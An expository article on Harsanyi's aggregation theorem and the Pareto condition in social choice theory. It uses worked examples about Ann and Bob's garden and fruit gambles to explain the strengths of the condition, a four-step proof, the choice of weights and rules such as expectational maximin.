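# Harsanyi's theorem and the Pareto condition: must an aggregation rule respect unanimous preference?

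## What it means for an aggregation rule to respect unanimity

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, is about how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. Roughly, if each person and society as a whole rank risky options by expected utility, and society adopts any ranking of two options that all its members share, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The premise about shared rankings is called the Pareto condition, and it is the only premise that ties society's ranking to its members' rankings. Anyone who designs or judges a rule for combining preferences must decide whether to impose this condition and in what form.

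### Rankings in, one ranking out

An aggregation rule turns the rankings or utilities of several people into one social ranking, which orders the options from better to worse and allows ties. The social ranking may be that of a government planner, a committee, or a private person trying to judge impartially.

Suppose Ann and Bob own a strip of land between their houses. They could plant a garden, put up a shed or pave it for parking. Ann ranks the garden above the shed and the shed above parking. Bob also puts the garden first, but he is indifferent between the shed and parking. An aggregation rule takes these two rankings and returns a single one.

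An aggregation rule must also return a ranking for the preferences that Ann and Bob might have had instead. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, wanted people to choose the rule before they find out what anyone prefers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties count, so two people can hold 169 combinations of rankings, and a complete rule for Ann and Bob is a table with 169 entries. Some familiar procedures cannot fill in every entry of such a table. For example, majority voting among three people can put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle and not a ranking.

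### Three strengths of the condition

The Pareto condition comes in three main forms:

- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Strong Pareto: Pareto indifference holds, and also, if nobody prefers the second option and someone prefers the first, society prefers the first.

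Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, state the strong Pareto condition more compactly. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, society must too, and if someone also strictly prefers x, society must strictly prefer it. Applying the first half in both directions gives Pareto indifference.

Both owners of the strip of land strictly prefer the garden to the shed and to parking, so weak Pareto requires society to rank the garden first. Bob is indifferent between the shed and parking, so weak Pareto does not settle how to rank those two, but strong Pareto requires the shed to rank higher because Ann prefers it. Pareto indifference does not apply to any pair here. If Ann were also indifferent between the shed and parking, it would require society to rank them equally.

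A few toy rules show how much the three forms differ. The points rule in the last row gives 2, 1 and 0 points to each person's first, second and third choices, splits the points between tied options, and adds up each option's points.

| Rule | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Ann's ranking | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Copy Bob's ranking | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
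| Copy Bob's ranking, but put the cheaper option first when he is indifferent | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Add up points | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

A rule that always reverses Ann's ranking satisfies Pareto indifference, because any two options she is indifferent between remain tied when her ranking is reversed. A dictatorship satisfies weak Pareto, because the dictator strictly prefers whatever everyone strictly prefers. So satisfying either condition alone is not much reason to favor a rule.

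For any pair of options, say the shed and parking, Ann and Bob share a strict preference in 50 of the 169 combinations. Both are indifferent in 9, exactly one is indifferent in 60, and they have opposite preferences in 50. Weak Pareto therefore settles the social ranking of the pair in 50 combinations and strong Pareto in 119. These figures count the logically possible combinations and don't measure how likely each one is. The share that weak Pareto settles falls quickly as the group grows, to about one combination in 7,000 with ten people. For a large group choosing between options that involve no uncertainty, respecting even strict unanimity looks like an easy demand because such unanimity so rarely comes up. It is easier to find when the options are uncertain, since one can often construct two gambles that every member of a group ranks the same way even though the members disagree about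 the outcomes.

No form of the Pareto condition prevents a third option from affecting how a rule ranks two others. Arrow's 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* gives the example of a club election with three voters and four candidates, in which first to last places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. All three prefer x to y, and the points rule ranks x above y, as the Pareto condition requires. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. But if y drops out and the remaining places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7, so x beats z only when y is running. Arrow excluded this with a separate requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the social ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two.

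### Lotteries, prospects and utility

Most real options have uncertain results, and there are two quite different ways to describe them. A lottery gives outcomes with stated probabilities that everyone accepts, as a bet on a fair roulette wheel does. A prospect assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world and leaves the probabilities out, as a bet on a horse race does: this much if the grey wins, that much if the bay wins. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace the study of lotteries to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and that of prospects to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved that a person whose preferences over prospects satisfy certain axioms ranks them as if she had probabilities of her own in mind. Two people at the racetrack will usually have different ones. (Usage varies. Some philosophers write "prospect" for an option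 with known probabilities as well.)

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to get these utilities from preferences alone. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, with other fruit in between. We set her utility for a banana at 1 and for a coconut at 0. She then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. She presumably takes the gamble at s = 0.99 and the strawberry at s = 0.01, and she is indifferent somewhere in between. If she is indifferent at s = 0.7, her utility for a strawberry is 0.7. Likewise, if she is indifferent between an apple and the gamble at s = 0.4, her utility for an apple is 0.4.

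The same numbers also give the utility of gambles Ann has not yet considered, such as an even chance of a strawberry or an apple. If we replace each fruit with the banana gamble she finds equally good, she has a half chance of a 0.7 chance of a banana and a half chance of a 0.4 chance of one, which comes to 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 overall. So the mixed gamble has utility 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. Calling this utility "expected" means only that we found it by swapping equivalents and multiplying probabilities.

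The swaps are legitimate only if Ann's preferences satisfy four axioms. She must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her comparisons must not form a cycle (transitivity). If she prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both must not reverse her preference (independence). And no outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, reverses a strict preference (continuity). Continuity guarantees that a point of indifference like 0.7 exists.

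A scale of this kind is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility, and its expected values reproduce a person's ranking of lotteries. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. If we had given the coconut 10 and the banana 30, the strawberry would get 24, the apple 18 and the even gamble between them 21, which is still their average. The scale also extends past its endpoints. If Ann is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of grapes and a 0.2 chance of a coconut, grapes get 1/0.8, or 1.25, on the original scale. The calibration does not let us compare Ann with Bob. The strawberry is at 0.3 for him and 0.7 for her, but we can't yet infer who would enjoy it more, because each number only places the strawberry between that person's own coconut and banana.

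### Agreement before and after the outcome is known

When options are uncertain, "what everyone prefers" is ambiguous, because people may agree about a gamble without agreeing about any of its results. Ex ante Pareto applies the Pareto condition to lotteries or prospects, before anyone knows how things turn out. Ex post Pareto applies it only to final outcomes. Each can take the weak, strong or indifference form.

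Suppose Ann and Bob each get utility 1 from a banana, 0.4 from an apple and 0 from a coconut, and each cares only about his or her own fruit. They can each have an apple, or they can toss a fair coin, with the winner getting a banana and the loser a coconut. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it to the apples, and ex ante Pareto requires society to prefer it too. Ex post Pareto does not, because whoever wins, the loser prefers the apples to the result. A planner who accepts only the ex post condition may rank the apples higher, perhaps because the toss is certain to leave someone with a coconut.

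Ex ante Pareto is more demanding than ex post Pareto, since a certain outcome is also a lottery, one that gives that outcome with probability 1. Ex post Pareto can't rank gambles for society unless it is combined with a principle about choice under uncertainty. The most modest candidate is statewise dominance, which says that if one prospect has the better outcome in every state of the world, it is the better prospect. This principle constrains any single ranking, whether an individual's or society's, and uses no probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between ferns and a lawn for the garden, and both would prefer the ferns whether the summer is wet or dry. Ex post Pareto then ranks the ferns higher in each state, so statewise dominance ranks them higher overall. The same argument does not apply to the coin toss.

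Mongin and Pivato point out that society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after uncertainty is resolved, while also obeying expected utility, so long as everyone uses the same probabilities. When people's probabilities differ, society generally cannot do all of this. The problem does not arise in Harsanyi's theorem because it concerns lotteries, whose probabilities are the same for everyone.

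### Where the requirement comes from

The classical utilitarians judged arrangements by total happiness. Economists came to doubt that anyone could compare one person's utility with another's, and many adopted a weaker standard, under which an arrangement is optimal if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In Arrow's example, repealing an excise tax and suitably redistributing income could benefit everybody, but many redistributions would do so and this standard does not select one. Abram Bergson proposed to fill the gap with a "social welfare function", whose form depends on the ethical views of whoever writes it down. Harsanyi's 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from this function. Bergson did restrict its form by holding that where all individuals but one are indifferent, the community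 should follow that individual's preference, which is close to strong Pareto.

Textbooks usually list weak Pareto among the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem. With more than two options, no rule can handle every combination of individual rankings, always return a ranking, satisfy weak Pareto and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and avoid making one person a dictator. In 1950, however, Arrow derived weak Pareto from independence and two other conditions instead of assuming it. The first is that, for any two options x and y, some combination of individual rankings makes society prefer x to y. The second is that an option never falls in the social ranking because someone comes to like it more. Suppose that x moves to the top of everyone's list in such a combination and nothing else changes. By the second condition, society must still prefer x to y, and now everyone does too.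 By independence, only the individual rankings of x against y matter, so society must prefer x to y whenever everyone does. This argument makes weak Pareto harder to reject than a bare assumption, because a critic who accepts Arrow's framework has to say which of the three conditions is wrong.

Few have wanted to reject the Pareto condition. Arrow later remarked that it is "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). To avoid the impossibility, Peitler and Schlag relax independence or the assumption that the ranking of two options never depends on what else is available. They keep the Pareto condition and even strengthen it, treating it as the minimum one can ask of a benevolent planner.

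Harsanyi had a more philosophical reason for the Pareto condition. He wanted moral judgments to rest on individuals alone, not on "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values" (quoted by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk). In 1955 he assumed only Pareto indifference and suggested the strong form in a footnote. He later called the philosophical assumptions of the theorem "almost trivial". This is understandable, because if Ann and Bob both want the garden, it is hard to say on whose behalf anyone could object to ranking it first.

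When everyone strictly prefers one option to another, weak Pareto gives no weight to rights, equality or the motives behind those preferences, except where these have already shaped what people prefer. The economist Amartya Sen thought this could make the condition too strong on moral grounds. He also proved that a rule that must handle all possible preferences cannot both satisfy weak Pareto and give each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail.

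Anyone judging an aggregation rule has several questions to answer before requiring it to respect unanimity. What else must be true of the rule if it satisfies this condition for lotteries as well as for certain outcomes? If it must add up utilities, who sets the weights, given that each person's scale has an arbitrary unit? Should Ann's preference for the garden count if she wants it partly to annoy a third neighbour, or because she has mistaken hemlock for parsley? Bob might agree with her only because of beliefs she thinks are false. A gamble might give people fair chances but leave them with very unequal outcomes. If any of this makes the full condition too strong, how much of it can one keep?

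## Deriving the weighted sum from the Pareto condition

The proof of Harsanyi's theorem has four short steps and assumes only Pareto indifference. The other forms of the Pareto condition then restrict the signs of the weights.

### The theorem

Take a finite list of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Suppose that n people each rank these lotteries in line with the expected-utility axioms, and that society does too. Choose any vNM utilities U₁, …, Uₙ for the people and W for society. If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

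W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, calls this Harsanyi's Aggregation Equation. The constant b aligns the zero of society's scale with the zeros of the individual scales and doesn't affect the ranking. The a's are the weights, and so far they could be positive, negative or zero. Whether a sum of vNM utilities is what utilitarians had in mind is a separate and disputed question.

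The theorem applies to one fixed set of preferences, whereas a complete aggregation rule covers every possible combination of preferences. The theorem therefore allows the weights to change between combinations, so Ann could count double when she likes gardens and half when she likes sheds. D'Aspremont and Mongin list this among Sen's main objections in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If the weights depend on the utilities they multiply, the formula only resembles the utilitarian rule.

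### A proof in four steps

We represent each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities it gives to the people concerned. A lottery that gives Ann 0.5 and Bob 0.2 becomes the point (0.5, 0.2). If we toss a fair coin to choose between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries give, so the point for the mixture lies halfway between their points. Other mixing probabilities give other points on the same line. The attainable points therefore form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. This step requires people to agree on the probabilities. If Ann thought the coin was biased and Bob thought it was fair, her coordinate and his would lie different fractions of the way between their values under the two lotteries.

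If two lotteries have the same point, everyone is indifferent between them. The Pareto condition then requires society to be indifferent too, so W gives them the same number. Society's utility is therefore a function f of the point alone, and does not depend on other differences between lotteries, such as whether Ann and Bob win together or at each other's expense.

The third step uses the assumption that social preferences also satisfy the expected utility axioms. If lottery p has point u and lottery q has point v, then a mixture that yields p with probability λ and q otherwise has point λu + (1 − λ)v and social utility λW(p) + (1 − λ)W(q). So f(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v), which means that f preserves mixtures.

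Finally, any function on a convex set that respects mixtures is a weighted sum plus a constant. With two people, suppose f is 0 at (0, 0), 0.6 at (1, 0) and 0.4 at (0, 1). The point (0.4, 0.3) is a mixture of these three, with probability 0.4 on (1, 0), 0.3 on (0, 1) and 0.3 on (0, 0), so its value must be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36. The point (0.8, 0.6) lies outside the triangle that the three points span, but (0.4, 0.3) is halfway between it and (0, 0). Since f is 0 at (0, 0), half the value at (0.8, 0.6) must be 0.36. The value there is therefore 0.72, which is also 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.4 times the second. With more people, we likewise fix f at enough points to span the attainable set, average to get the points between them, and extrapolate along straight lines to reach the rest.

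Little of this is specific to people or welfare. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove the result for any function that produces lists of numbers and has a convex range. If a Pareto-like condition ties one entry of the list to the others, that entry must be a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Harsanyi's own proof was less general because he tacitly assumed that, for each person, there is some pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. As d'Aspremont and Mongin recount, Domotor in 1979 and Border in 1981 showed that the theorem does not need this assumption.

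### The same argument with fruit

The geometric proof is quick, but it may not make clear why the utilities are added. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a derivation that makes this easier to see. They ask how good it is, socially, for Ann to get an apple and Bob a strawberry. On the earlier coconut-to-banana scales, Ann's utility for an apple is 0.4 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.3.

We also set a scale for social utility, giving 1 to the outcome in which both get bananas and 0 to the outcome in which both get coconuts. Let w be the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v that of the reverse. We want to find x, the social utility of the apple and the strawberry.

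| Step | Claim | Assumption used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some number x between 0 and 1 measures the apple and strawberry on society's scale | Pareto places the outcome between the endpoints; expected utility supplies the number |
| 2 | Two coin tosses are equally good. In one, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both coconuts. In the other, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his, and the loser gets a coconut | Pareto |
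| 3 | An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is as good as a 0.4 chance of a banana for Ann, and otherwise a coconut, with a coconut for Bob either way | Pareto |
| 4 | That outcome therefore has social utility 0.4w, and by the same reasoning a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has 0.3v | Expected utility |
| 5 | The first toss in step 2 is worth 0.5x and the second 0.5(0.4w + 0.3v), so x = 0.4w + 0.3v | Expected utility |

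Step 2 holds because each person has a half chance of their own fruit in both tosses, so nobody prefers one toss to the other. This step lets us replace an outcome in which Ann and Bob both receive something with a lottery in which one or the other does. Once the two benefits are in separate branches, expected utility adds them, just as probabilities add. The weighted sum thus comes from the arithmetic of probability, which the Pareto condition lets us apply to people.

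The weights w and v must sum to 1, because the outcome in which both people get bananas has a social utility of 1 and gives each person a utility of 1. If w is 0.6 and v is 0.4, the formula gives the apple and strawberry a social utility of 0.36, as in the geometric example. The second toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other does better. Anyone who thinks this makes it worse than the first has to reject step 2, and with it the Pareto condition for lotteries.

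### What each form of the condition adds

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. The rule that reverses Ann's ranking puts a weight of −1 on her utility and 0 on Bob's. A society that is indifferent between all lotteries also satisfies the condition, with a weight of 0 on everyone. With only this condition, the theorem shows that the social ranking can be represented by a weighted sum of individual utilities, but not that any of the weights are positive.

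Weak Pareto normally excludes negative weights. Suppose society's utility were Bob's minus half of Ann's, and compare a lottery that gives Ann 0.2 and Bob 0.5 with one that gives them 0.6 each. Both prefer the second lottery, but society's utility is lower under it, at 0.3 instead of 0.4. When all combinations of utilities are attainable, any negative weight produces a case like this, because we can give the person with the negative weight a large gain and everyone else a tiny one.

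Weak Pareto also implies Pareto indifference, as long as there are two lotteries r and s such that everyone strictly prefers r to s. Suppose everyone is indifferent between p and q, but society strictly prefers q. We mix a small chance of r into p and the same chance of s into q. Everyone now strictly prefers the first mixture, but if the chance is small enough, society still prefers the second. This violates weak Pareto, so society cannot strictly prefer q to p.

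The proviso about r and s matters when people have opposite interests. Suppose Ann wants the garden, Bob wants to avoid it, and both are indifferent between the shed and parking. Any change in the chance of a garden that pleases one of them displeases the other, so they never share a strict preference and weak Pareto never applies. It therefore allows society to prefer parking to the shed, although no weighted sum of their utilities can produce that preference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) uses an example with this structure and credits it to Weymark. A designer who wants the theorem's conclusion in every case should impose Pareto indifference directly.

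Weak Pareto still permits weights of zero, so a dictatorship satisfies it. Strong Pareto rules out a zero weight on Bob if there is a pair of lotteries between which only he has a preference. With no weight on Bob, society would be indifferent between the two, but strong Pareto requires it to share his preference. In general, as Mongin and Pivato state the theorem, strong Pareto lets us choose weights that are all positive.

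### When the weights are not unique

The word "select" is used because several sets of weights may describe the same ranking. Suppose a third neighbour, Carol, has a utility that always equals the average of Ann's and Bob's. The four sets of weights in the table then produce the same social utility for every lottery.

| Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
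| 2 | 2 | −2 |

The four lines are different ways of writing the same ranking, which satisfies strong Pareto. Carol seems not to count on the first line and to be a dictator on the third, and the rule seems to work against her on the last, but none of these descriptions is right. Because weights can mislead in this way, it is safer to audit a rule by checking how it ranks options than by reading off its weights.

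For given utility scales, the weights are unique exactly when nobody's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Equivalently, for each person there must be two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent, which Harsanyi tacitly assumed. This condition fails for Carol, because she is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are. It always fails in large groups with few possible outcomes. With five outcomes, at most four people can have independent utilities, so the weights for a group of a thousand are never unique.

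The theorem restricts society's ranking to the extent that its members agree on how to rank some lotteries, so in a diverse group it may not restrict the ranking at all. Suppose Ann cares only about getting the garden, Bob only about the shed and Carol only about parking, and each gives utility 1 to the favorite and 0 to the other two. Society can attach any positive numbers to the three outcomes, say 5, 2 and 1, and the result is a weighted sum with weights 5, 2 and 1. The Pareto condition excludes nothing, because any change of lottery that improves one person's chances worsens someone else's. If we learn that a rule for this group maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights, we learn only that it obeys expected utility.

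### A rule that breaks the condition

Most people who dislike the weighted sum object that it ignores how utility is distributed. A natural alternative is to judge each outcome by the utility of the worse-off person, and each lottery by the expected value of that utility. Economists call this expectational maximin. It requires some way of comparing Ann's utility with Bob's, which we assume for now.

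In the earlier example, two apples give Ann and Bob utilities of (0.4, 0.4), and a coin toss for a banana gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both prefer the toss because its expected utility for each of them is 0.5, compared with 0.4 from the apples. But whichever way the coin lands, the lower utility is 0, so expectational maximin gives the toss a score of 0 and the apples a score of 0.4. It therefore ranks the apples higher, even though Ann and Bob both prefer the toss.

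The rule obeys expected utility, and with only these three outcomes it also satisfies Pareto indifference, because no two different lotteries give Ann and Bob the same pair of expected utilities. By the theorem, the rule must therefore be a weighted sum. Social utility equals 2 minus twice Ann's utility minus twice Bob's, which gives 0, 0 and 0.4 for the three outcomes as required. A rule intended to protect the worse-off person therefore ranks these lotteries exactly as a rule that minimizes total utility would.

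If we add the outcomes in which both get bananas or both get coconuts, Pareto indifference fails too. A coin toss between those two outcomes also gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, but its expected lower utility is 0.5, while that of the toss with one winner is 0. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, trace this comparison to the economist Roger Myerson, who raised it in 1981 as an objection to utilitarianism. Step 2 of the fruit derivation uses the same comparison.

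One could try to keep the concern for the worse off and still respect unanimity by first computing each person's expected utility, then ranking lotteries by the lower of the two.

| Rule | Apples | Coin toss | Weak Pareto | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lower utility | 0.4 | 0 | violated | satisfied |
| Lower of the two expected utilities | 0.4 | 0.5 | satisfied | violated |
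| Sum of the expected utilities | 0.8 | 1 | satisfied | satisfied |

The second rule satisfies weak Pareto because if both expected utilities rise, so does the lower one. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, because if neither expected utility changes, the lower one stays the same. It violates strong Pareto, since raising only the higher of the two leaves the score unchanged.

The same three outcomes show how the rule breaks independence. It ranks the apples, which score 0.4, above Ann getting the banana, which scores 0. If we mix each option with a half chance that Bob gets the banana, the apples become a lottery that gives Ann 0.2 and Bob 0.7, with a score of 0.2. Ann's banana becomes the original coin toss, with a score of 0.5. The ranking has reversed, although we made the same change to both options. A planner who follows this rule would choose the toss over the apples and then, on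 seeing that Ann had won, want to go back to the apples. Some economists, following Peter Diamond, think independence is the wrong requirement for society in cases like this. Anyone who agrees with them can reject the theorem's conclusion without giving up weak Pareto.

### Nearly respecting unanimity

Nascimento shows that an aggregation rule that departs only slightly from unanimity still resembles a weighted sum. The result relaxes only the Pareto condition and still assumes that society and individuals follow expected utility theory exactly. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, society may still prefer y, but its utility for y may exceed its utility for x by at most a small number ε.

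This relaxed condition holds exactly when some weighted sum with no negative weights, plus a constant, stays within ε/2 of society's utility for every option. Call this sum, including the constant, S. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then S(x) is at least S(y). Since society's utility differs from S by at most ε/2 at both options, its value for y can exceed its value for x by at most ε. The converse is harder to prove and relies on a minimax theorem. A parallel result holds for Pareto indifference, with weights of any sign.

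The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of society's utility. If society's best outcome has utility 1 and its worst 0, then ε = 0.1 allows society to prefer y to a unanimously favored x only if the preference is weak enough that mixing a one-in-eleven chance of the best outcome into x, and the same chance of the worst into y, would eliminate it. Rescaling Ann's or Bob's utility makes no difference, because the weights adjust.

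When there are finitely many outcomes, the bound is exact. The distance from society's utility to the nearest weighted sum without negative weights is half of the worst violation. We can check this on expectational maximin, with each person getting either a banana or a coconut. The worst violation is the one between the two coin tosses, which give everyone the same expected utilities but score 0.5 and 0. So the nearest weighted sum should be 0.25 away, and it is the average of the two utilities minus 0.25:

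| Outcome for Ann and Bob | Lower utility | Average minus 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |

If the apples and the single bananas are the only outcomes, the fit is much worse. Society's utility then ranges from 0 to 0.4, and the worst violation is also 0.4, so the nearest weighted sum gives everyone zero weight and assigns 0.2 to every outcome. Nascimento notes that the result is trivial whenever ε is as large as the range of society's utility.

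If society's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum, the two must agree on any pair of options that the sum separates by more than ε, but they may disagree on closer pairs. The approximate version of strong Pareto also does not guarantee that all the weights are positive. Nascimento gives a counterexample with a single person, and needs a stronger condition to obtain positive weights. Still, the stability result shows that a critic who accepts expected utility and allows only negligible exceptions to unanimity cannot end up with a rule that is far from Harsanyi's weighted sum.

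### Without expected utility

The other escape is to weaken expected utility. Much of Harsanyi's result survives as long as everyone uses the same probabilities. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish two results that people often confuse. The aggregation theorem above yields weights and uses no comparisons between people. What they call the utilitarian theorem assumes such comparisons and yields an unweighted sum. They generalize this second theorem, assuming that welfare is comparable between people and that a single ranking covers the lotteries any individual might face. This ranking need not satisfy completeness, continuity or independence.

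Three axioms connect the individual ranking to society's ranking. First, society's ranking depends only on which individual lottery each person faces. Second, the two rankings agree on lotteries that are certain to leave everyone equally well off. Third, exchanging people's positions within one branch of a lottery doesn't change its place in society's ranking.

These axioms settle the social ranking completely. We can treat the outcome in which Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut as a coin toss with the same result on both sides. The third axiom lets us swap what Ann and Bob get on tails, so the outcome is as good as a fair toss for who gets the banana. Each person then has a half chance of a banana, so by the first axiom this toss is as good as one in which both get bananas or both get coconuts. By the second, society values that toss as an individual would value a half chance of a banana.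 In general, society ranks options as an individual would if they had an equal chance of being anyone. This resembles Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, but that is a different argument, which starts from such an observer. Mongin (1994) calls confusing it with the aggregation theorem very unfortunate.

If the individual ranking satisfies expected utility theory, the social ranking follows the sum of expected utilities, as Harsanyi thought. Otherwise, the social ranking can be egalitarian. For example, if the individual ranking orders lotteries by their worst possible result, the social ranking orders outcomes by the position of the worst-off person. This violates strong Pareto. If Ann rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while Bob stays at 0, the worst position is still 0, so the social ranking is indifferent between the two outcomes even though Ann gains and Bob loses nothing.

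McCarthy and colleagues show more generally that, given their axioms, independence for individuals is essentially equivalent to a version of strong Pareto for society. Combined with only the third axiom, that version implies a form of expected total utility, apart from a technical qualification. So the Pareto condition and independence are more closely connected than they look in Harsanyi's proof, and a designer who accepts the three axioms cannot easily keep one and drop the other. The rule that ranks by the lower of two expected utilities satisfies weak Pareto without independence only because it violates the third axiom. Under this rule, exchanging Ann and Bob on one side of the coin turns a certain banana for Ann into a fair toss and raises the score from 0 to 0.5.

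Dropping completeness or continuity changes the theorem less. Without completeness, some lives are not comparable, and without continuity, some goods can be infinitely more important than others. If independence still holds, society can still add up utilities, but each utility may be a vector instead of a single number. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas extend the weighted version of the theorem to these cases without assuming comparisons between people.

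Gustafsson and colleagues derive expected utility for society from weaker premises about risk. One main premise is statewise dominance, in a form that also applies when two options are equally good in some states. The other is stochastic dominance: if one option gives each person at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of well-being as another, society must rank it at least as high, and higher if someone's chances are better. This is a cautious version of ex ante Pareto, because it requires society to follow people's preferences about gambles only where one gamble is better on any reasonable attitude to risk.

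Their proof begins by showing that people whom a choice does not affect cannot influence it. Suppose society prefers a garden to a shed for Ann and Bob when Carol is rich, and prefers the shed when Carol is poor. A fair coin decides whether Carol is rich or poor, and there are three plans:

- Always build the garden.
- Build the shed if Carol is rich and the garden if she is poor.
- Build the garden if she is rich and the shed if she is poor.

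The third plan gives society what it prefers in both states, so by statewise dominance it beats the first, which beats the second. But the second and third plans give each person the same chances. Ann and Bob have a half chance of each building, and Carol has a half chance of wealth. Stochastic dominance therefore requires society to be indifferent between the two plans, so the original pattern of preferences is impossible.

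With at least three people, equally likely states, a complete ranking of sure outcomes and two technical conditions, this implies that society maximizes the expected total of φ₁(u₁) + … + φₙ(uₙ), where uᵢ is person i's level of well-being and each φ is some continuous increasing function. One of the technical conditions, which the authors consider contentious, requires that a change in one person's well-being can always make up for whatever happens to the others. They can drop this condition if the population may vary. In that setting they apply stochastic dominance only to people who are certain to exist, and only when the same reordering of the states works for all of them. An egalitarian can accept this narrower premise and still prefer the toss in which Ann and Bob win or lose together. But combined with the other axioms, the premise again yields an additive rule, which is indifferent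 between the two tosses.

The functions φ can decide between the coin toss for a banana and the apples. The toss gives each person a higher chance of more than 0.4 but a lower chance of at least 0.4, so neither option dominates the other and the dominance premises leave the choice open. If φ is the square root for both people, the toss scores 1 and the apples about 1.26, so society chooses the apples. A designer who imposes only dominance can give extra weight to the badly off with an additive rule, but that rule will sometimes go against a preference that Ann and Bob share.

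## Setting the weights and interpreting the utilities

A designer who accepts expected utility and the full Pareto condition must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities, but this leaves most conflicts between people unresolved. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the only banana, and whoever misses out gets a coconut. With weights of 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob, society gives the banana to Ann, while with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 it gives the banana to Bob. Both rules respect every preference that Ann and Bob share, so the Pareto condition gives no reason to choose one over the other.

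### Rescaling a utility changes its weight

A weight has meaning only relative to the utility scale it multiplies. In the earlier example, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob had a social utility of 0.36, of which Bob's strawberry contributed 0.12. We can write that contribution in many ways, depending on the scale we choose for his utility. In the last row of the table, we suppose that Bob is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of grapes and a 0.2 chance of a coconut.

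| Bob's scale | Strawberry | Bob's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut 0, banana 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Coconut 0, banana 100 | 30 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Coconut 0, grapes 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The social ranking is the same in every row. We could make both weights equal to 1 by running Ann's scale from 0 for a coconut to 0.6 for a banana, and Bob's from 0 to 0.4. So an unweighted sum is not automatically impartial. Someone who adds Ann's scores out of 10 to Bob's scores out of 100 gives Bob about ten times the weight, perhaps without noticing.

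Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves that a rule that avoids the choice of units by using only people's preferences must be dictatorial if it handles every combination of vNM utilities and satisfies strong Pareto and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a weight of 1. Ann gains 0.2 if they build a garden instead of a shed, and Bob loses 0.1, so society prefers the garden. Multiplying Bob's utility by three doesn't change his preferences, but he now loses 0.3, so society prefers the shed. The only way to prevent such rescaling from changing the ranking is to give one of them no weight. A rule that counts both people therefore needs more information, either about how their well-being compares or about how each of them ranks other options.

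### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but vNM utility may not measure it. A scale can represent someone's ranking of lotteries without measuring how well off they are. Sen objected in 1977 that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) starts from this remark.

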